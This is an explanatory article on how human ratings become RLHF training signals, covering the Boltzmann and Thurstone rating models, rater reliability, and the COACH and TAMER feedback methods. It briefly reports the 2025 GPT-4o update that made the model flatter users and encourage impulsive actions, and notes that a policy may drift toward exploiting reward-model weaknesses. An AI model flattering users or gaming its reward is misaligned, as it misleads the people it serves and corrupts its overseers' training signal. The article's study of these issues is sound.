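# How people score AI outputs, and the rating models that reward learning assumes

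## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule for what makes an output good. A program can check a sum, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactful. So people score outputs, give them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose the better of two answers. A second program learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions guide the AI system's training. To build this second program, developers have to assume something about how people form their judgments. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, and a score of 6 out of 7 means something different under each.

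### From one rater to a trained system

A rater is a person who judges an AI system's output, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A rater compared two answers to a prompt asking who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

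This judgment is a pairwise choice. The rater could instead have scored each answer on its own, say from 1 to 7. The wrong answer would probably get a 1 or a 2. GPT-4's answer is harder to score because it is correct and careful but rather long for a question that two words would answer. One rater might give it a 7 and another a 5, even if both would choose it over "Jacob Zuma" without hesitation.

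OpenAI collected both kinds of judgment for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure. About 40 contractors scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no items, such as whether an answer gave harmful advice. They also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the scores to help evaluate the system and the rankings for training. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Choices from the same ranking are not independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the choices into one dataset, the model they were training overfitted after a single pass. They therefore kept the choices from each prompt together.

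Each choice enters the dataset as a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an output. To build it, they removed the last layer of a language model, which normally produces the next word, and had the model output a single number instead. They trained it to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

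Once the raters had finished, the language model wrote answers to prompts from a further set of 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to favour answers with higher scores. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, a system may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model and are no better for the user.

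At this stage the system learns from answers that no rater has seen. If the developers misread what the raters' judgments meant, that error will affect how the reward model scores every new answer.

### How developers collect judgments in 2025 and 2026

Paid comparisons are still central. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the chat models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two responses. They also answered set questions, such as whether the model had refused a harmless request, and rewrote some of the poor responses. The developers filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to favour long or emoji-heavy responses.

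Such data is expensive. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. Some teams ask annotators for both scores and comparisons in the same session. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer separately on criteria such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side.

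Feedback from users costs far less, and there is far more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used one million examples from conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, labelling a response 1 if the user had pressed and held it to leave a heart, and 0 otherwise. Hearts are rare, so the researchers raised their share of the data to 10%. They used the resulting reward model alongside a safety model and a helpfulness model, the latter based on experts' pairwise choices. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy and kept two, continued conversation and thumbs up, which they used only to select training examples.

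OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other signals, to teach its models. An update that month added this feedback as an extra reward signal, and the new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an early diagnosis that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

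A newer practice is to grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The ten criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, taking each from a different culture and period, and conveying a sense of mystery. A language model usually does the grading. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, in the form given by *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

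*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model in this way on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. Grading for the whole run cost about $12. The average score on prompts outside the training set rose from 0.756 to 0.795, with the largest gains on style, phrasing and format. Rubrics still depend on human judgment, but much of it happens earlier, when somebody decides which criteria count and how much. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, legal annotators wrote the criteria and a model scored the answers. People then checked the resulting pairs, and the test set includes only those where their verdict matched the automatic one.

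### Why training needs a rating model

Before training, a reward model produces more or less arbitrary numbers. Developers adjust it to make the judgments in the dataset as probable as possible, which they do by reducing the average loss. The loss for each judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater did. If the model implied an 80% chance that the rater would pick GPT-4's answer, and the rater picked it, the loss is 0.22. If the rater picked the other answer, "Jacob Zuma", the loss is 1.61.

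The 80% is difficult to model because a reward model outputs only one number per answer, say 3 for GPT-4's and 1 for the other. Those numbers alone don't determine how often a person would choose the first answer. It could be always, nine times in ten, or, if raters are tired and careless, hardly more than half the time. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the loss "under-specified" until somebody defines this probability. Such a definition is a rating model, an assumption about how a person's judgment arises from what they value. Nearly all the systems described above that learn from choices use the same rating model, in which the probability of choosing an answer rises smoothly with how much its reward exceeds the other's.

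Knox and colleagues use "preference model" to mean the rating model, whereas Nie and colleagues use it to mean a reward model.

Learning from scores or buttons requires a rating model, just as learning from choices does. To learn from a score of 6, developers need to specify how likely a 6 is for an answer of a given quality. The heart-based reward model only predicts whether a heart will appear, but using that prediction as a reward assumes that people leave more hearts on better answers. Leaving a heart is also optional, so a 0 can come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who never reacts to anything.

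It helps to keep three questions apart:

- What does the person value? One rater of the South African answers may care most about accuracy, and another about brevity.
- How does the person turn that into a response? Two raters who value the same things may still differ, because one of them expects more from a chatbot or is not paying attention.
- How does the interface record the response? The options on the screen, and what developers later do with the answers, can both remove information.

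The way judgments are recorded can also change the data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that had no middle, so raters who saw no difference still had to favor one answer. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. For Llama 2, however, Meta required a larger gap in reward where raters had reported a stronger preference. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much.

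All of this assumes that the rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute that assumption for many of the questions raters face.

### Reward, return, value and policy

Rating models use a few terms from reinforcement learning, which a small grid can define. The grid is one square high and seven squares wide, with a goal in the last square on the right. A robot starts in the third square, four moves from the goal. A reward is the number the robot receives at each step, and here every move earns −1 until the robot reaches the goal. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and the best policy here is always to go right.

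The return is the total reward over a whole run, which is −4 under the best policy. The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state on. If the robot follows the best policy, the third square has a value of −4, the fifth −2 and the first −6. Lambert warns that "value" can also mean a moral principle, and that papers in this field do not always separate the two senses.

A rater watches two segments, which are short stretches of the robot's behaviour. In one, the robot moves right twice, and in the other it moves left twice. A segment's partial return is the sum of its rewards, which is −2 for both. Most people would presumably choose the segment that heads for the goal. Knox and colleagues show a similar pair and suspect their readers will choose the same way.

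The reward function that developers learn from this choice depends on the rating model they assume. If they assume that raters look only at partial return, the true rewards predict that raters will choose each robot equally often. When raters keep choosing the robot that moves right, the reward model can then fit their choices only by giving moves to the right a higher reward than moves to the left, which is not how the task works. If developers instead assume that raters also count the value of the square where the robot ends up, the totals are −4 for moving right and −8 for moving left, and a reward of −1 per move already explains the choice.

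Chatbots are usually a simpler case. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. Many methods also treat each prompt as separate from the next, so an answer's value is its own reward, with no rewards from later steps to add.

### Four answers to score

Even in this simpler case, an answer's worth does not determine its score. The invented numbers below show the worth of four answers to three prompts, along with the worth of a typical answer and the best possible answer to each prompt. All of them are on the same scale, which is not the 1-to-7 scale the rater uses.

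| Prompt | Answer | Worth of this answer | Worth of a typical answer | Worth of the best possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | C | 6.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Prompt 1 might be a request that most systems handle badly. Prompt 2 might ask for a detailed travel plan, which can be very useful to the user and which systems usually do well. Prompt 3 might ask for the capital of a country, where no answer can be better than the correct one and systems nearly always give it.

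A rater sees each answer on its own and scores it from 1 to 7. C is worth more than the others, but worse than what people usually get for its prompt. D is worth no more than A, but nobody could improve on it. Which of the four should get the highest score?

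## The assumption that people choose the better output with random error

Most reward models rest on the assumption that raters perceive how good an output is, make a random error, and report the result. Under this assumption, the best output is the most likely to get the highest score. An output's score doesn't depend on how good the answers to a prompt usually are, or on how much better this one could have been.

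### How the formula works

For pairwise choices, the assumption has a name, Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same shape to describe the energies of particles. It is the smooth rule that nearly all the systems described earlier use to learn from choices, and its exact form is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

The left side is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B. On the right, u is the worth of an answer, exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) sets how reliably raters pick the better answer. When β is 0, they are equally likely to pick either answer, and as β grows, they get closer to always picking the better one. If answer A is worth 6 and answer B is worth 5, a rater chooses A with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 2.

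| Gap in worth | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

Doubling the gap has the same effect as doubling β, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether the answers are far apart or the raters are careful. Developers therefore usually leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and let the size of the rewards account for it. With rewards of 3 and 1, as in the earlier example, a rater then has an 88% chance of choosing the first answer. Knox and colleagues note, however, that β still matters when developers add other terms to the loss, because rescaling the rewards could interfere with those terms.

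Adding 10 to the worth of both A and B would not change the predicted choices either, because the formula uses only the gap between them. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), choices determine the learned rewards only up to a constant. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so a developer with only their choices could learn that A is better than B, but not whether either is better than C or D, which answer a different prompt.

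Raters' errors help show how much better one output is than another. If every rater always chose A over B, the data would show that A was better but not by how much, since a reward gap of 5 and a gap of 50 would produce the same choices. Training would then keep pushing the two rewards further apart until something else stopped it.

### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The idea of random error around a true value goes back to Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. He noted that one person comparing the same two samples on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He explained this by proposing that each sample produces an impression that varies around its most common level, and that people pick whichever sample seems better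 at that moment.

Thurstone gave these impressions a normal distribution, or bell curve. In his simplest version, Case V, all samples have the same spread, and an unusually good impression of one sample has no effect on the impression of the other. This gives almost the same probabilities as the Boltzmann formula above. If the spread is set so that both rules give 0.73 for a gap of 1, then for a gap of 2 Thurstone's rule gives 0.89 and the Boltzmann rule gives 0.88. They differ more when one sample is much better. For a gap of 4, the worse sample wins about 7 times in 1,000 under Thurstone's rule and 18 times in 1,000 under the Boltzmann rule.

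The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the Boltzmann version for chess players in the late 1920s, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They gave each item a positive number and set its chance of winning at its share of the pair's total. If that number is exp(u), A gets about 403 and B about 148, so A's chance of winning is 403/551, which is again 0.73. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) explains that Bradley came to the subject through taste and smell tests, where people tire quickly and can judge a few samples more easily than many. He cites a test of both rules on typewriter carbon papers that found very similar results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also describes the fitted models as usually very similar.

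The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning error. His Choice Axiom requires that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available. Knox and colleagues credit the formula to both Luce and Roger Shepard, who published a version in 1957, and note that it is a common model of choice in economics and psychology.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that Thurstone's fluctuating impressions lead to Luce's rule if they follow a double exponential distribution, which resembles a bell curve but is skewed. Some other distributions also work for pairs, but this is the only one that works once people also choose among three options. Yellott also derived the distribution from an example. Suppose someone may take one drink from a tray with a coffee,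 a tea and a milk, and then one from a tray with ten of each. The chance of taking coffee should presumably be the same both times. Among Thurstone's models, only the one with double exponential impressions guarantees this.

### Random error in single scores

In the simpler model used for scores, a score equals the answer's worth, converted to the rating scale, plus a random error that averages zero. Developers can then train a reward model by regression, adjusting its predictions to minimize the average squared difference from the raters' scores. The best prediction for an answer is the average score that raters would give it.

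If higher worth always means a proportionally higher score, the four answers rank by worth, with C first, A and D tied, and B last. Errors in single scores may easily change this order. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on the table's scale. One rater's score for C would then exceed another's score for A only 64% of the time. With 25 raters for each answer, C's average would exceed A's 96% of the time.

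Scores put answers to different prompts on one scale, which choices between answers to the same prompt cannot do. However, scores also vary with the rater's mood. Thurstone noticed that somebody in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples. This raises the scores when the samples are rated separately, but cancels out when the rater chooses between them.

### Does each output have a stable worth?

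Developers usually apply the Boltzmann formula under four assumptions: each output has a stable worth, the chance of choosing the worse of two outputs depends only on the gap in their worth, the other options don't affect that chance, and β is the same for all raters.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, reject both the first premise and the last. They argue that feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. A doctor may judge an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Raters lose energy and motivation during a session, and they learn about the system as they go. Lindner and El-Assady point out that even a benchmark that simulates mistakes, such as skipping comparisons and giving too much weight to recent events, uses no human data. Their paper poses 18 research questions but offers no replacement model. It shows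 what the formula leaves out but doesn't measure how much each omission matters.

One reason an output's worth to a rater can shift is that the rater learns something. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people as choosing by the Boltzmann formula using their current estimate of the rewards, which approaches the truth over time. A rater who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will prefer the wrong answer about who holds the office, and a higher β only makes the rater choose it more consistently. After looking it up, the rater will choose the correct answer. A reward model that assumes one fixed worth has to treat one of these choices as random error.

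Items a rater saw earlier can also shift their judgment, and some raters may have no settled opinion before they are asked for one. Later sections discuss both problems.

### Do errors depend only on the gap?

Under the Boltzmann formula, two answers that differ by 1 are equally hard to tell apart whether they are one-line facts or ten-page travel plans. Thurstone's full law gave each sample its own spread, which allowed for people judging some samples consistently and others hardly at all. If the gap is 1 and both samples have a spread of 1, people choose the better one 76% of the time. If one sample is ambiguous, with a spread of 3, this falls to 62%. Thurstone dropped the separate spreads in Case V to simplify the calculation, and recommended that case only for rough measurement.

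Errors can also be biased in one direction. People who work through comparisons quickly may favour whatever is on the left of the screen. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe FactorBT, which extends the formula to estimate how strongly each rater responds to such irrelevant features. Bradley found that the basic model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products well. When it didn't, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed people whenever they compared such an item with another.

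People's choices between gambles can depart widely and systematically from the option with the higher average payoff. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared people's choices in 9,831 problems with the rule of always taking that option, and found a correlation of only 0.48. It would be a mistake to set a gamble's worth equal to its average payoff and call the rest random error, because people may value a safe $5 more than a 50% chance of $10. The result doesn't refute the Boltzmann formula, which could still hold if worth reflected such preferences.

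The mistake matters more when developers infer rewards from people's choices. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from their behaviour.

### Do the other options make a difference?

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer retell the best-known objection to Luce's axiom, which comes from the economist Gerard Debreu. A traveller chooses between a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, and is equally likely to take either option in any pair. Luce's rule then gives each of the three a probability of one third. But the buses differ only in colour, so the traveller may well take the train more often than either bus. Something similar could happen when a rater picks the best of three answers and two are near-copies.

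In the decoy effect, an option that nobody should want changes the choice between the other two. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two products, such as a phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and a phone for $350 with a rating of 60. Another group also sees a third phone that is worse than the $350 phone in every respect, but not worse than the $130 phone in every respect. People who see the third phone are more likely to choose the $350 one. Under Luce's axiom, no fixed worths can produce this result, because adding an option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged.

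Itzhak and colleagues ran the same test on language models, which now do some of the grading in place of people. With a decoy, Mistral-Instruct chose the more expensive target 24 percentage points more often, while Flan-T5 chose it 18 points less often.

When raters see only two answers at a time, there is no third answer on the screen to act as a decoy. But InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers together, so their preference between two of them may have depended on the others.

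People's choices on separate pairs can still conflict with each other. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) offered people a series of gambles in which the prize fell a little at each step while the chance of winning rose a little. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the first and last, where the difference in chances was obvious. Their preferences therefore formed a circle. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of this in an earlier session, so his result shows that such circles exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

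A single circle of preferences is not evidence against the Boltzmann formula, because random errors also produce circles. With a β of 1, a rater who compares every pair among A, B and a third answer worth 4 will choose in a circle about 13% of the time, or 6.4% in each direction. The formula requires the two directions to be equally likely, a condition that Hamilton and colleagues trace to work by Luce and Patrick Suppes. Tversky's participants kept going round in the same direction, which random error does not explain.

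If developers fit the formula to such data anyway, they get the closest match it allows. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this match depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Suppose raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by 70% to 30%. If all three pairs are equally common, the reward model gives the answers equal rewards. If raters compare X and Y ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the reward model ranks X first, Z second and Y last. This order contradicts the raters' preferences on two of the three pairs, and it results from the developers' choice of what to compare.

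The formula can also fit perfectly because of how developers built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. A good fit on such data is therefore not evidence about how people choose.

### Does one β hold for every rater?

Suppose half the raters have a β of 2 and the other half choose at random. The better answer then gets 69% of all choices when the gap is 1 and 75% when the gap is 4. A reward model fitted with a single β for all raters will rank the answers correctly but badly underestimate large gaps relative to small ones. In this example, it will estimate the second gap as only about 1.4 times the first, when it is actually four times as large.

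Shejole and colleagues estimate the worth of the items and the reliability of the raters together. Each rater gets a separate β between −1 and 1, where 0 means random clicking and a negative number means that the rater tends to pick the worse item. The algorithm repeatedly uses the current estimates of worth to work out how often each rater picks the better item, then estimates worth again with more weight on the reliable raters. Doubling every worth and halving every β would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the overall spread of the worths to remove this ambiguity. *Relatively Rational* (2024) shows that if all raters share the same values, the ratios between their βs can be estimated from their choices without any extra calibration data.

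The gains on real data were small. In one dataset, 4,091 people had made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. The basic formula ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the version with separate βs 79.21%. The dataset already excluded people who failed on easy pairs, which probably left less to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and an older method that also models reliability did slightly better. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the basic formula lost much of its accuracy, while the methods that model reliability lost far less.

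These methods work only if the raters have the same preferences. Bradley reports a small test in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first taster preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second taster preferred it in seven of ten. Each taster had clear preferences, but the diets hardly differed in the pooled results. An algorithm that looks for unreliable raters could easily misclassify raters with minority tastes as careless.

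The same rater may also be more reliable on some questions than on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore proposes setting β separately for each judgment, according to how reliable developers expect that judgment to be.

### When errors average out

Few people defend the formula as an accurate description of the mind. According to Decision Science News, Luce himself offered the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He wanted any failure to show which part needed work. Lindner and El-Assady concede that simple models make learning more tractable and that realistic ones will probably make it harder.

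*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a more principled defence of the Boltzmann formula. It shows that the formula is the right one for developers who know only that people's choices are good enough on average and want to assume nothing else, because it leaves the choices as unpredictable as that one fact permits. The lower people's standard of "good enough", the lower the β. This is a reason to start with the formula when nothing more is known about the raters, but a weaker reason to keep it once experiments have shown in which direction they err.

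The practical defence of this assumption is that errors may cancel out over many judgments, but errors that raters share do not. If eleven raters compare A with B, and each independently chooses A with probability 0.73, the majority will choose A about 95% of the time. Now suppose B is longer, and every rater treats length as if it were worth 2 extra points. B then seems to be worth 7, and each rater chooses A with probability 0.27. The majority is now wrong about 95% of the time, and adding raters would make a wrong majority even more likely.

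In most training datasets, few people judge the same pair, so the averaging happens inside the reward model, which pools judgments about similar answers by giving those answers similar rewards. Errors cancel if they are unrelated to any feature the model can detect in the text. Careless clicks therefore cancel, but a bias toward long answers or emojis does not, which is why Meta's developers filtered their pairs for both. Thurstone similarly considered it safe to pool people's judgments unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements".

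*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, a Boltzmann model with a β learned from data approximated many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards. Setting β too high was especially harmful because developers then treat each mistake as strong evidence of what people prefer. Lowering β limits that damage but cannot reverse a shared bias. If 73% of raters choose the longer, worse answer, any positive β still implies that the longer answer is better.

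### Segments and partial return

For a single chatbot answer, worth is just the reward. For a segment of behaviour, developers also have to decide what makes the segment worth something. The usual choice is the partial return, so the formula becomes:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (partial return of first − partial return of second)))

This combines an assumption about what raters look at with the assumption that a smooth curve turns a gap into a probability. In the grid example, the robot's two segments tie on partial return, so the curve gives each a 0.5 probability of being chosen, whatever the value of β. If raters also count the value of the final square, the gap is 4, and with a β of 1 the curve gives a probability of 0.98 that they choose the segment in which the robot heads for the goal.

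Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return, because only the second car has lost reward for touching the wall, yet the researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second. Their own model keeps the Boltzmann curve but replaces partial return with regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. The example is therefore an argument against partial return rather than the curve, whereas the decoy effect is a problem for the curve whichever fixed measure of worth developers put into it.

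## Scores as comparisons with what the rater expected

A chatbot answer that impresses someone who expected little may disappoint someone who is used to better ones. A model that assumes raters report an output's worth with random error treats this difference as noise, while expectation-based models treat it as part of the judgment. Some expectation-based models assume that the rater compares an output with what the agent usually does, and others that the rater judges unfinished behaviour by where it seems to be heading.

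### Better or worse than usual

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is a method for training an agent from live feedback while a person watches it act. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built it on the idea that feedback reflects the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's state and a is the action it takes. V(s) is the total reward expected from s if the agent keeps its current behaviour. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the agent takes a in s and then returns to its current behaviour. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the agent does on average in that state, and negative if it is worse.

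For a chatbot answering a single question, the advantage is the answer's worth minus the average worth of the chatbot's answers to that prompt. If the typical answer in the earlier table stands for that average, the four answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Worth of this answer | Worth of a typical answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 6.5 | 8 | −1.5 |

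A should now get the highest score and C the lowest, even though C is worth more. D gets no credit, since nearly every system can name a capital city. Developers would still need a rule for turning advantages into scores from 1 to 7, perhaps with 4 meaning "about what I expected".

The baseline doesn't affect a rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt, because the Boltzmann formula uses only the difference in their rewards. This kind of baseline therefore matters mainly for single scores and for buttons such as thumbs up.

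### An experiment with a virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on an agent's past performance. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest route around them.

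After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero.

Each dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as the participant had been led to expect, and on the third it always took the alright dog's detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third trip. The step was the same for everyone, so only the dog's history differed.

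| Dog's earlier behaviour | What the advantage predicts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. Responses in the bad group differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points in all three groups.

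Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns, but the trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness is a poor explanation for the newer result, because it would not make trainers switch from punishment to praise.

The results are strong evidence that past performance affects feedback, but they fit the advantage formula only loosely. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than before, so the formula predicts feedback near zero, but the dog received −18.3. Participants may also have compared its path with the shortest route, or they may have been losing patience after punishing the detour twice already.

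The participants were also teaching. Someone who wants a dog to improve may reward a half-right step as encouragement, even if they don't think the step is good. A contractor who scores answers from an unnamed language model has less reason to do this, and may not know how well the model usually performs.

### Why praise fades

If feedback follows the advantage, praise for a fixed behaviour shrinks as the agent adopts it. Suppose an agent chooses between a good action worth 6 and a poor one worth 2:

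| How often the agent takes the good action | Average worth of its actions | Feedback for the good action | Feedback for the poor action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 4 | +2 | −2 |
| 90% | 5.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 | −4 |

The good action is the same in every row. By the last row, the trainer expects it and so gives it no praise, but would criticize a lapse more than in any earlier row.

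Feedback on a mediocre action can even change sign. Answer B, worth 5, earns +3 when the chatbot's typical answer is worth 2, but −2 once its typical answer is worth 7. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping and consider it a useful way to teach, since a trainer can reward a rough attempt and then stop accepting it when the learner can do better.

COACH can learn from fading praise because it uses feedback only to adjust the policy. Positive feedback makes the last action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include a critic, which estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, the trainer does this instead. Trainers cannot see the agent's policy directly, so they have to estimate it from what the agent does.

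TAMER, an older method (Knox and Stone, 2008), has an agent learn to predict a trainer's feedback on each action and then take the action with the highest prediction. It makes no allowance for fading praise. In Tetris, the agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that TAMER's rating model assumes the trainer has a fixed ideal policy in mind. It also assumes that feedback reflects how good an action is under that policy, regardless of the agent's recent behavior, so a good action should earn as much praise the hundredth time as the first. TAMER fits its predictions of the feedback by minimizing squared error, like a reward model trained on single scores.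 If the trainer's praise for an action fades, the predictions fall and the agent learns to value the action less.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for moving forward, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

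In a wider comparison, COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer taught in stages. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave less praise over time, which suits COACH. Ordinary users might not do this.

According to Zhang and colleagues, some trainers mainly reward correct actions, others mainly punish mistakes, and some hardly respond at all. Trainers also use silence differently depending on whether researchers have told them that the agent will treat it as approval or disapproval.

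Developers can try to find a method that works under several rating models. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered trainers who report an action's immediate reward, its advantage, or only whether it was correct. They found that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it doesn't account for how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent. Like many such algorithms, E-COACH may converge to behaviour that no small adjustment would improve, even if better behaviour is possible.

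### From trainers to users

A reward model trained on scores gives each answer one fixed reward, as TAMER does for each action. This is a problem if raters score answers against what they usually get. Suppose raters score answer A, which is worth 6, when the typical answer is worth 4, and again a year later when the typical answer is worth 6. Its score would fall from +2 to 0, and a reward model trained on both sets of scores would settle on about +1. The model would also learn to favour the style of the older answers, because raters judged those more generously.

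Something like this may have happened to an early agent that learned from people's feedback in an online chat room. MacGlashan and colleagues note that its developers reported difficulties as feedback diminished. The users may have come to expect good behaviour, or they may have lost interest. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the COACH finding and describes trainers' feedback as closer to an advantage than a reward. It does not settle whether the same holds for other signals that depend on an agent's current behaviour.

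Research on customer satisfaction has a similar idea, called expectation disconfirmation, in which satisfaction depends partly on whether a product turned out better or worse than the customer expected. Those expectations might come from advertising, reviews or a rival product, so even a first-time user can be disappointed.

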